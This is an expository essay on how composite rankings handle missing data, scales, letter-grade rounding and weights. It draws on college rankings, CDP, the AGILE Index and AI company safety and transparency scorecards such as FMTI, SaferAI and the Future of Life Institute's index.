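In *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, an article in Reed's magazine, Lydgate (2019) presented the findings as proof that U.S. News had pushed the college down 52 places because it would not fill in the form. The students were more cautious in their paper. They concluded that U.S. News had underrated Reed but found no general penalty for non-reporting colleges. Berea College did not report in 2009 either, and its score was close to the prediction. The 2019 data did not show which colleges had refused, so the students had to assume that Reed was the only one. Their evidence that Reed's rank was wrong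 is much stronger than their evidence about the cause.

The paper also repeats a claim from Reed's website that U.S. News assigns colleges that do not respond a value one standard deviation below the mean on certain key statistics. The students found no other source for this. Even a rule this harsh would leave some colleges with an incentive to withhold data. If scores follow a bell curve, about one college in six falls below that level and would gain by not reporting. In the example of the five companies, the rule would first give companies that do not report 21.7, so the company with 10 would stop reporting. The value would then rise to 37.6, so the company with 30 would stop, and then to 53.7, so the company with 50 would stop too.

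The threat of a low rank may still encourage colleges to answer. For the 2019 ranking, 92% of ranked institutions returned the survey. Lydgate reports that St. John's College in Maryland rose from 123rd to 56th in 2014, the year it started cooperating again. Such a large change in one year was probably due more to the data than to changes at the college.

The theory also requires truthful answers, which pressure to answer does not guarantee. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, published on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, found that several figures supporting Columbia's high rank were inaccurate or highly misleading. FLI faces the same risk because it has to take companies' official reports on trust.

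### From an F to a separate label

CDP, a nonprofit, asks companies about their environmental impact on behalf of investors and large purchasers, and scores the replies from D- to A. Until recently it gave an F to companies that did not respond to a request from investors. CDP explained that an F meant it did not have enough information and was "not a reflection of a company's environmental stewardship", but few people who see an F are likely to read it that way.

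Most companies did not answer despite the F. More than 29,500 received one in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *'Far Too Many' Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022), while over 18,700 disclosed, 233% more than in 2015 (Carrier Management, 2022). By 2025 the number disclosing was more than 22,100, according to CDP. The F may have contributed to this growth, but more than 680 investors and 280 large purchasers were also asking for the data in 2022, and a company can ignore a bad grade more easily than a request from a major customer.

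For 2026, CDP marks companies that do not respond, or provide too little information, as "Did not disclose". The label is more accurate than an F because it describes only what CDP knows. Companies still have a reason to respond if investors treat the label as worse than a D-. But if analysts remove non-disclosing companies before calculating an industry average, a company that expects a D- has more reason not to respond. Publishers of AI scorecards could use the same label, but they would need to decide where to rank the companies that receive it.

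### Reputation, law and trade secrets

Changing the rule for missing data might have little effect on what AI companies publish, because they may have bigger concerns than their place on a scorecard. A company deciding whether to publish its training data thinks about copyright lawsuits and competitors. Its safety disclosures depend on what the law requires and how the public might react.

Good evidence supports this view. FLI notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, and a legal department cares more about a fine than about a few points on an index. Many companies also decline to take part in ratings, including ten that the Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted but did not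 score. Revealing trade secrets has a cost of the kind that Verrecchia described, and for some figures it may outweigh any penalty on a scorecard.

Scores do seem to matter when disclosure is easy, as companies' replies to their draft transparency scores showed. The scoring rule is most likely to determine whether a company publishes results that it already has and could release at little risk. Even without a deliberate plan to exploit the rule, someone documenting a new model who has ten test results and room for eight will probably leave out the two worst.

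The law will fill only some gaps. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from their published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. The critical safety incident reports it requires go to a state agency and are not public records. The EU's Code of Practice likewise has companies send much of their safety documentation to the European Commission's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary. A regulator may therefore learn about an incident that an index based on public reports never counts, and the company would keep a clean record on the scorecard.

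No study has shown that an AI company withheld a result to improve its score. The three main company ratings mostly score missing data as zero or use expert judgement, so companies have had little opportunity to gain by withholding results. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave if a rater began filling gaps with averages.

The reply also does not address companies that withhold results for other reasons. If a company hides a poor test result only because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, peer imputation overrates it as much as if it had hidden the result to improve its score.

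## Common scales and letter grades

Investment is recorded in dollars, job adverts as counts per thousand, and laws as yes-or-no answers. After dealing with gaps in the data, raters have to put these measures on one scale before they can add them up. There are four common ways to do this.

Min-max scaling is the simple method from the first section, with 0 for the lowest value and 100 for the highest:

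$$y = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A standard score counts how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average, where $\mu$ is the mean of all countries and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A rank scale keeps only the order. If there are $n$ countries and a country is in place $r$, one simple version gives it

$$y = 100 \times \frac{n - r}{n - 1}$$

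A fixed rubric is a rule that the raters write in advance. The rubric in the next table gives 100 points for private AI investment above \$30 billion, 50 for \$3 billion to \$30 billion, and 0 for anything less. The five investment figures are the made-up ones from the discussion of medians.

| Investment | Min-max | Standard score | Rank scale | Fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
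| \$2 billion | 1 | −0.57 | 25 | 0 |
| \$4 billion | 4 | −0.51 | 50 | 50 |
| \$10 billion | 11 | −0.32 | 75 | 50 |
| \$83 billion | 100 | 1.99 | 100 | 100 |

Min-max scaling and standard scores preserve the relative size of the gaps between countries, so a single outlier pushes the other four countries' scores close together. The country with \$10 billion invests ten times as much as the one with \$1 billion but scores only 11 points higher on the min-max scale. Taking logarithms first would put it 52 points ahead. Ranks remove the outlier's influence, but they treat the step from \$1 billion to \$2 billion as equal to the step from \$10 billion to \$83 billion. Rubric scores depend on where the thresholds lie. In this rubric, \$4 billion and \$10 billion get the same score, while \$2 billion and \$4 billion are 50 points apart.

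### Scores that depend on who else is in the ranking

The first three methods score each country relative to the others being rated, so adding one country can change every other country's score and even reverse the order of two countries already included. In this example, the total is the average of two min-max scores.

| Country | AI patents per 100,000 people | AI job adverts per 1,000 | Total with A, B and C | Total after D joins |
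|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 75 | 62.5 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 80 | 55 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 20 | – | 50 |

B leads A until D is added with 20 adverts per 1,000, which halves the advert scores of A and B. B loses more because adverts made up more of its total, so A now leads even though nothing about A or B has changed.

The AGILE Index grew from 14 countries in its 2024 edition to 40 in 2025. Zeng and colleagues track the original 14 by ranking them only against each other. This keeps newcomers from taking places between them but does not undo the change of scale. The team also increased the number of indicators from 39 to 43 and revised its method for filling in missing data. Any of these changes could have contributed to China overtaking the United States.

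The team's explanation, looser American policy on AI legislation, is plausible because AGILE scores legislation with a fixed rubric, so adding countries to the index cannot change a country's score. A country gets 100 points if it has a comprehensive national AI law or binding order in force, 50 if it has only a published draft or an approved law not yet in effect, and 0 otherwise. Repealing an executive order while new bills are pending would cut that score from 100 to 50. But the scoring rules still list the United States as an example of a country that gets 100, so it is unclear which score the team used.

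Fixed rubrics can also hide differences between countries. All 40 countries have published a national AI strategy, so they all get 100 points on that indicator. South Korea, which had passed its AI law but not yet brought it into force, got the same 50 points as a country with a first draft. Countries with plans for a law but no public draft, such as Indonesia, get no points.

A fixed standard scores each company or country independently of the others, so it can give all of them low scores. Adding xAI to the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not change any other company's score, and the best overall grade on the Future of Life Institute's index is a C+. A relative scale always gives the leader a high score. Min-max scaling, for example, would turn Anthropic's 34% in SaferAI's ratings into 100. Many of AGILE's scores are relative, so although its tier cutoffs of 50 and 60 points look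 like pass marks, a place in the top tier mostly shows that a country does better than the others in the index, not that its governance is adequate.

### AGILE's formula

For data such as patents and publications, AGILE starts from the standard score and stretches it:

$$y = 25 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + 50$$

An average country gets 50, and each standard deviation above or below the mean adds or subtracts 25 points. The team then limits scores to between 0 and 100, so any country at least two standard deviations above the mean gets 100.

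The limit matters most for the largest AI powers. Zeng and colleagues find that the United States makes 30.43% of the 40 countries' contributions to leading open-source AI projects. If no other country contributes more, the American figure must be at least 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The formula would give it at least 135 points, but the limit reduces this to 100, so the United States could lose part of its lead without its score falling. The limit keeps one country from dominating an indicator but hides differences between countries above it.

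Where size matters, the team averages a score for the total and a score for a ratio, such as the figure per person. A large country that scores 100 on its total and 50 on its figure per person gets 75.

When data are lopsided, the cut-off at the bottom of the scale rarely has any effect. In the investment example, the country with \$1 billion would get 35 points, and it would still get 34 with no investment. Two raters who both say they score missing data as zero can therefore give a country very different scores. If a rater enters a zero for a missing investment figure before applying the formula, the country gets 34 points, but if the rater enters it afterwards, the country gets 0.

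The published method defines $\sigma$ as the "statistical variance", which is the square of the standard deviation, but the team almost certainly means the standard deviation throughout. The same passage refers to adjusting the "standard deviation" to compare smaller values better. Dividing by the variance would also make the scores depend on the unit of measurement. With investment in billions of dollars, all five countries in the example would score between 49 and 52. With the same figures in trillions, the top country would get 100 and the other four would get 0.

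A second step, "percentile-fit normalization", is for data in which a few countries have very large values and the rest are close together. Zeng and colleagues write that after each round of standardisation they remove "one percentile of scores" and repeat the process on the remaining data until they have four quartiles. One percentile of 40 countries is less than one country, so they probably mean a quarter of the countries, starting from the top. The table uses this interpretation for eight made-up countries, removing two in each round.

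| Value | Formula applied once | Repeated rounds | Repeated rounds, each group confined to a quarter of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 58 | 58 | 90 |
| 10 | 43 | 98 | 74 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 66 |
| 4 | 38 | 84 | 46 |
| 3 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| 2 | 36 | 75 | 19 |
| 1 | 35 | 25 | 6 |

Applying the formula once puts the bottom six countries within eight points of one another. Repeating it spreads them out but changes their order. The country with a value of 10 scores 98 because it has the highest value in the second round, while the country with a value of 30 scores only 58. The team must therefore take another step to put the four groups back on one scale, which the published method does not explain. Giving each group its own quarter of the scale, as in the last column, would restore the order. The scores would then be close to a ranking, with the country at 30 only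 ten points behind one with more than three times its value.

### How the Future of Life Institute assigns letters

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grade in letters. Staff convert these to numbers, average them within each domain, average the six domains and convert the result back to a letter. FLI calls the values of the letters (2.0 for a C, 2.3 for a C+, 2.7 for a B- and so on) "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company must reach a letter's value to earn it. All 24 overall grades in the last three editions fit this rule. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, although it is much closer to a B-, while OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C and xAI's 0.65 an F. In summer 2025, Anthropic also got a C+ for 2.64.

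Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine grades in the summer 2026 edition: Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Rounding down is legitimate, but it means a single lower grade can matter more than a single higher one. If six of seven reviewers gave a company a C+ and the seventh gave it a C, the average would be 2.26 and the published grade would be a C. If the seventh gave it an A instead, the average would be 2.54 and the published grade would still be a C+.

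The domain grades follow the same rule, so averaging the published letters gives a total that is too low. For the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition, the shortfall ranges from 0.06 points (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai). The F band is the widest, running from 0 up to 0.7, while the other bands up to an A are 0.3 or 0.4 points wide. Mistral's 0.33 and xAI's 0.65 are therefore both Fs, although the gap between them is ten times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+.

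### Movements between editions

The next table compares the scores the Future of Life Institute published in winter 2025 with those in its summer 2026 edition, the latest on its website as of early December 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
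| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |

OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far and the company kept its C. If one of five reviewers raised a company's grade in a domain from a C to a B, the domain average would rise by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03. That would have kept OpenAI at a C+. In winter 2025, the same change would have lifted Meta from sixth place to fifth, because xAI, Z.ai and Meta scored 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10. Three such changes would have put Meta fourth.

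A steady overall score can also hide changes in domain grades. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but four of its six domain grades rose and two fell. Risk assessment dropped from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A- to a B+. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment even though its grade also fell from a B to a C+.

The scores of xAI, which did not return its survey, and DeepSeek fell too far for rounding or one reviewer to explain. But DeepSeek scored 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47 over three editions, and its safety practices are unlikely to have improved that much in a few months and then nearly reverted. Because there is so little published evidence about DeepSeek, its grades probably depend more on how reviewers interpret missing information than on its practices. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined between the last two editions.

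FLI also added two indicators in 2026, on major safety incidents and on military use, both in the current harms domain. That domain is one sixth of the total, which limits their effect. DeepSeek's grade there fell from a D+ to a D-, which accounts for between 0.05 and 0.17 of its 0.55-point overall fall. The rest came from domains whose indicators had not changed. Even with the new indicators, four of the eight companies in both editions improved their current harms grade, two kept the same grade and two did worse.

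### When the test changes

FMTI's average fell much further, from 57.93 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and the team had changed both the indicators and the list of companies. Wan and colleagues count 55 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition as new, 36 as adapted from old ones and only 9 as unchanged. Five companies left the index and four joined, so nine appear in both editions. Tracking only those nine separates out the effect of the changed list.

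| Companies in the average | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 57.9 | – |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | about 55 | about −2.5 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | about −6 |
| All 13 in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from who was in the index. Half of the whole fall is due to the arrival of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should use 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. The paper also prints 43 and 28, but those figures do not fit the published average.)

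The remaining 6 points are harder to interpret because they mix stricter questions, different models, new ways of gathering information and real changes in what companies disclose. Some questions got harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for. Others got easier, since companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them.

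Some of the decline is real. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text), and Meta said how many chips it had used. In 2025, none of the three disclosed this information, which a change in scoring could not explain. Although the average fell, IBM's score on the new test rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. The other seven companies' scores all fell, Mistral's by the most.

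The earlier rise in the average, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, needs similar care, although the indicators and marking standards stayed the same. Companies first wrote their own reports in 2024, and according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), information they released for the first time during the process added 14.2 points to that year's average. The public gained that information, but a team searching only public sources, as in 2023, would have recorded a much smaller improvement. Scores on the labour behind training data also rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies reported using no outside workers. Leaving out the three companies that did so lowers the 2024 figure to 36%.

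The nine unchanged indicators are too few for a precise comparison, since each would be worth 11 points out of 100. A better method is to run the old and new versions of a test in the year it changes. The FMTI team would have to score the nine returning companies on the old questions as well as the new ones, which would take a lot of work. FLI's reviewers would only need to grade the current harms domain twice, with and without the two new indicators.

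## How much each part counts

Once the indicators share a scale, raters decide how much each one counts. In a weighted average, the weights work as exchange rates. If safety testing has a weight of 40% and transparency 20%, a company that loses one point on testing can make up for it by gaining two on transparency. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that compilers of indices nevertheless choose and present their weights as measures of importance. A domain with a large weight can have less influence on the final scores than one with a small weight.

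### Where weights come from

Many raters give every indicator the same weight, which is easy to explain and protects them from accusations of skewing the result. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, which rates countries on the United Nations' development goals, defends equal weights because the goals are indivisible and unequal weights would introduce the raters' own opinions. But 57 of its 166 indicators concern the environment, so the environment makes up 34% of the score, a share that depends only on how many environmental indicators the researchers found. *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)*, which describes a public transport index, rejects equal weights because subjects with more variables would count for more.

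Other raters ask experts to set the weights. In a method called budget allocation, each expert divides a number of tokens, say 100, among the indicators. The argument for this is that some safety practices matter more than others and specialists are best placed to judge which. But specialists disagree. They also assign tokens by importance, whereas the formula uses the tokens to set how many points on one indicator make up for a point lost on another. An expert who gives testing 40 tokens and transparency 20 may not accept that two points of transparency are as good as one of testing.

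Raters can also ask the public how much each part should count. The OECD's Better Life Index, which covers quality of life, invites people to rate the importance of each dimension. As *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes, people differ in what they consider important, so any single set of weights is open to dispute.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, described earlier, gives more weight to indicators that move together. Methods based on entropy, a measure of how unevenly values are distributed, give more weight to indicators on which the companies or countries differ most. These methods keep personal opinion out of the calculation, but the resulting weights don't reflect anyone's view of what matters. If every AI company were equally unprepared for losing control of a future system, an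 entropy method would give preparedness no weight. Paruolo and colleagues mention an index of market regulation that switched from principal component analysis to a simpler and more transparent method. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise in which experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight and a computer calculates the values in between.

A fourth approach gives each company or country the weights that suit it best. The technique, data envelopment analysis, looks for the weights that bring a company's total as close as possible to the highest total anyone gets with the same weights:

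$$S_c = \max_{w}\; \frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ci}}{\max_k \sum_i w_i x_{ki}}$$

Suppose company A scores 80 on testing and 40 on transparency, B scores 50 and 70, and C scores 45 and 35. A has the highest score when all the weight is on testing, and B does when it is all on transparency, so both get 100%. C does best with equal weights, which give it 40 points, or 67% of the 60 that A and B each get. So C can't attribute its lower result to the choice of weights.

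Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) say the technique removes the raters' subjective choice of weights and the influence of the scale on the result, but that other subjective decisions remain. It is far too generous for safety ratings, because a company could put all its weight on the one thing it does well. Google DeepMind would get full marks alongside Anthropic on the letter grades in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, because both have a C+ in risk assessment. Raters can prevent this by limiting how far the weights may vary, but then they have to choose the limits.

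### Hidden weights in the company scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its release and use, so those are also the weights of the three domains. The roughly even split is a by-product of how many questions the team thought worth asking on each subject. A company that says nothing about its training data, computing power and labour loses about a third of the total.

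SaferAI's weights are harder to see because they are set at several levels. Stelling and colleagues give each of their four dimensions a weight of 25%. Within each dimension, they weight groups of criteria, and often smaller groups inside those, according to their own assessment of what matters for managing risk. A reader has to multiply the weights from every level to find out how much a single criterion counts.

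| Criterion | Weights at each layer | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies leaving some risks out of the framework | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Commits to halt development if the required controls are not in place | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Involves external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Has an executive risk officer | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Commits not to interfere with evaluators' findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.2% |

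If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would count for about 1.5%. The promise to halt development counts for twice that, but less than explaining why the framework leaves some risks out. Risk identification splits its 25% among only nine criteria, while risk governance has twenty, so the risk identification criteria tend to count for more. Someone who thinks a framework is worth little without a credible promise to stop would choose very different weights.

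The halting criterion still carries enough weight to matter. In the paper's detailed table, whose totals differ slightly from those in its summary, Meta gets 75% on it and Google DeepMind 10%. That difference is worth 2.1 points of the overall score, nearly all of Meta's lead of 22% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute published an older sheet of SaferAI's scores for five companies, which uses the same weights of 25%, 65% and 20% and gives Meta 90% on the criterion and Google DeepMind 10%.

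The only visible weights in FLI's index are those of its six domains, which count equally at 16.7% each. FLI leaves the weights inside each domain to its reviewers. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four in existential safety would be worth 4.2% of a company's total, and each of the ten in information sharing 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which would make up an eighth of the whole index.

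The same commitment can also count for less when one scorecard reuses another's dimensions. FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. If reviewers followed SaferAI's weights in that domain, a promise to halt development would count for a sixth of 3.25%, or about 0.5% of the FLI total.

Discretion lets a reviewer give more weight to a decisive fact, or less to a policy that the company ignores in practice. FLI acknowledges that this discretion is in tension with consistency between reviewers and domains. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential.

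An outsider therefore cannot tell what any reviewer gave weight to or how much the panel disagreed. An average of 2.0, a C, could come from six Cs or from three As and three Fs. An outsider also cannot tell how much influence each reviewer had. One person's grade makes up 5.6% of a company's overall score in a domain with three graders, but 2.4% in a domain with all seven. FLI could publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade for each domain without naming anyone.

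### Nominal and effective weight

The weights that raters publish are nominal weights. A component's effective weight is how much it moves the final scores. Paruolo and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when judging staff.

Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the last two, but the shares must add up to 100% when the scores are unrelated.) If almost everyone gets the same mark for teaching, that mark can do little to separate their totals.

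Rescaling the scores to equal variance does not solve the problem. Suppose the dean does this, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 while publications are unrelated to either. Teaching and administration scores each predict 66% of the variation in the total, while publication scores predict only 23%. The dean has in effect counted one quality nearly twice, and a researcher could fairly complain that publications matter less than the formula implies.

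To measure influence in real indices, the researchers use a statistic called the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson devised in 1905:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[\,y \mid x_i\,]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

$y$ is the composite score and $x_i$ is one component. $S_i$ is the share of the variation in $y$ that would disappear, on average, if all companies or countries had the same value of $x_i$. It equals the squared correlation when the relationship is a straight line, but it also works for curved relationships. The shares can add up to more than 100% because correlated components account for some of the same variation.

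They applied it to six published indices. In the 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index, life expectancy had a nominal weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, but their correlation ratios were 80% and 81%. All four components were strongly correlated across countries, so each one alone nearly reproduced the ranking. The researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

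A 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement* had the opposite problem, because its components were only weakly correlated. The ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching, had a weight of 20% and a correlation ratio of 21%. A survey of recruiters had a weight of 10% but a correlation ratio of 54%. In the Sustainable Society Index, two pillars each had a weight of two sevenths, but one explained about two thirds of the variation in the scores and the other less than a tenth, because the pillars were negatively correlated.

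Compilers cannot always correct this by choosing other weights. The researchers calculated the weights that would give each component its declared influence. For four of the five indices they tested this way, some weights would have to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing better on those components. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a workable solution, with weights of 16% and 41% for the two pillars that were supposed to count equally.

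In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) split a component's influence on the composite score into a part due to its correlation with the other components and a part that is its own. To find the second part, they predict the component from all the others and test how well the unpredicted remainder explains the composite score. If nearly all the influence comes from correlation, changing the component's weight will hardly matter, because the other components carry the same information. If the correlated part is negative, the components conflict, and the compilers may do better to publish them side by side without a total.

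An indicator on which every company gets the same result has an effective weight of zero, whatever its nominal weight. No company on the 2025 transparency index disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its model, so that indicator, with a nominal weight of 1%, lowered every score by a point and changed no one's place. In SaferAI's ratings, all twelve companies scored 0% for stating their tolerance for risk entirely in numbers, a criterion worth 2.3% of the total. A yes-or-no indicator separates companies most when about half of them satisfy it. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the transparency index's 36 indicators on release and use were each satisfied by at least nine of the 13 companies.

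### Effective weights in FLI's index

FLI's six domains have equal nominal weights, but companies' grades vary much more in some domains than in others. Existential safety grades run from F to D+, a range of 1.3 points, so that domain can separate two companies' overall scores by at most 0.22 points. Information sharing, where grades run from D- to B+, can separate them by up to twice as much, and governance by up to 0.5 points.

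An older definition of effective weight, from psychological testing, suits this case because the shares add up to 100%. It takes the covariance of a weighted component with the total, a measure of how far the two move together, and divides it by the variance of the total:

$$e_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i x_i,\, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Applied to the letter grades of the nine companies in summer 2026, it gives the following results.

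| Domain | Range of grades | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | F to B | 16.7% | 19.8% | 94% |
| Risk assessment | F to C+ | 16.7% | 18.9% | 89% |
| Information sharing | D- to B+ | 16.7% | 18.5% | 98% |
| Safety frameworks | F to B- | 16.7% | 17.5% | 92% |
| Current harms | F to B- | 16.7% | 14.6% | 67% |
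| Existential safety | F to D+ | 16.7% | 10.7% | 90% |

Existential safety contributes about half as much to the differences between companies as governance does. FLI would have to raise existential safety's nominal weight to about 25% for it to contribute a sixth of those differences.

The last column shows a close relationship between existential safety and the total, even though the domain adds little to the gaps between companies' total scores. The relationship is close because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got more than an F in existential safety, and they are also the top three overall. The other six all got an F, so the domain does nothing to separate them.

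Grades for current harms agree least with those in the other five domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- there and Meta got a D-, although Meta ranks above both overall. This domain also relies most on outside tests of the companies' models, so it adds information that the other five do not. Some of the agreement among those five may come from the same reviewers grading several domains.

The figures are approximate because FLI does not publish the averages behind its domain letters, and an F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. The reviewers may have seen differences between Meta and Mistral in existential safety that the letters don't show. If so, the domain's true effective weight differs from the estimate.

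A low effective weight is not necessarily a fault. FLI grades against fixed standards, so a domain where every company does badly still lowers their overall scores. Calculated from the letter grades, Anthropic's average is 2.55 with existential safety and 2.80 without it, the difference between a C+ and a B-. The domain matters a great deal for judging whether the industry is safe enough, but much less for ranking the companies.

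### Making up for a bad score

The way raters add up the domains also determines how far a strong domain can offset a weak one. An arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, allows full compensation, since every point lost in one domain can come back from another at the rate set by the weights. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which punishes unevenness:

$$y = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}$$

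A minimum rule gives a company the score of its worst domain, so higher scores in other domains cannot offset it. Suppose three companies have scores in three equally weighted domains.

| Company | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 10 |
| B | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A ranks above B only under the arithmetic mean. The minimum rule ties A with C, although A scores much higher than C in two of the three domains.

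Raters can also use a veto, which caps the total score when a company fails on something essential. The Global Index on Responsible AI has a milder penalty, a deduction of at most 10% for unacceptable government uses of AI. A country with excellent laws can therefore still score well despite such uses.

Another option, which Paruolo and colleagues suggest considering, is to compare companies in pairs. Each domain's weight goes to whichever company is ahead in it, and the company with more total weight wins the pair. Weights then measure importance, because the size of the lead no longer matters. However, a company can still win despite one terrible domain, as A would against B, by two domains to one. The method can also produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, in which case raters need a further rule to produce a ranking.

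On a few criteria, SaferAI instead lets a company take the better of two routes. For its safeguards against misuse, a company can earn a score by defining the measures precisely (60%) and showing that they are sufficient (40%), or by having a third party verify them. If the third-party score is higher, it replaces the weighted average of the other two. Stelling and colleagues reason that companies can reach the same objective by different paths, and that a company whose safeguards pass a strong outside check has less need to describe them in public. The rule has made no difference so far, either here or in the matching criteria on information security, because no company's third-party score was higher than the average of its other two.

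### What happened to the Human Development Index

The best-known switch between averages came in 2010. Until then the Human Development Index was an arithmetic mean, so a country could make up for short lives with high incomes at a constant rate. The United Nations Development Programme replaced it with a geometric mean of three dimensions:

$$y = (x_{\text{life}} \times x_{\text{education}} \times x_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

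The aim was to make the dimensions imperfect substitutes, so that a very low score in one would be harder to offset.

The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), objected that the change had greatly reduced the value of longer lives in poor countries. The change was meant to make low scores harder to offset, but it made it easier for the poorest countries to offset shorter lives with a little more income. With a geometric mean, a small gain in the life expectancy score is worth $x_{\text{income}}/x_{\text{life}}$ times as much as an equal gain in the income score. The two gains are worth the same in a rich country that scores 0.9 on both, but in a poor country that scores 0.5 on life expectancy and 0.1 on income, the life expectancy gain is worth only a fifth as much as the income gain. That poor country could make up for a fall in its life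 expectancy score from 0.50 to 0.48 by raising its income score from 0.100 to 0.105.

The three dimensions stayed balanced in the index as a whole after the switch. Paruolo and colleagues found correlation ratios of 84% to 90% for them in the 2010 edition, and the index would also have been balanced with an arithmetic mean. The objection is about the exchange rates that individual countries face, which a measure calculated across all countries does not show.

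A geometric mean would create the same kind of incentive in a company scorecard. With six equally weighted domains, raising the worst grade from a D- to a D (0.7 to 1.0) would lift the total by 6%, while raising a B to a B+ (3.0 to 3.3) would lift it by less than 2%. This helps if the company really improves its weakest practice, but it also rewards a token gesture in a neglected domain.

A geometric mean would also depend heavily on the numbers assigned to the lowest grades. Suppose one company has a B and a D- in two domains and another has two D+ grades. With a D- worth 0.7, the first company's geometric mean is 1.45 and the second's is 1.30. If a D- were worth 0.5, the first company's would fall to 1.22, below the second's. The arithmetic mean would put the first company well ahead in both cases. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. FLI counts an F as zero, so six of its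 nine companies would score zero overall.

### Is safety only as good as its weakest part?

The main argument against averaging safety grades is that harm comes from whatever a company neglects. Good testing does not make up for lax security if thieves steal the model, and neither good testing nor good security helps much if the company loses control of a system it uses internally.

Suppose a company faces three separate risks, and each letter grade down means ten times the danger, so that a B means a 0.1% chance of disaster, a C 1% and a D 10%. A company with grades of B, B and D averages 2.33, and one with three Cs averages 2.0. But the first has a 10.2% chance of at least one disaster and the second about 3%, so the average ranks the company with more than three times the risk first. A minimum rule gets the order right because the D accounts for almost all of the first company's risk.

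The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that a low grade means far greater danger. If risk rose only in proportion to each step down in grade, adding up the grades would reasonably approximate adding up the risks. No scorecard has established how its grades relate to the probability of harm.

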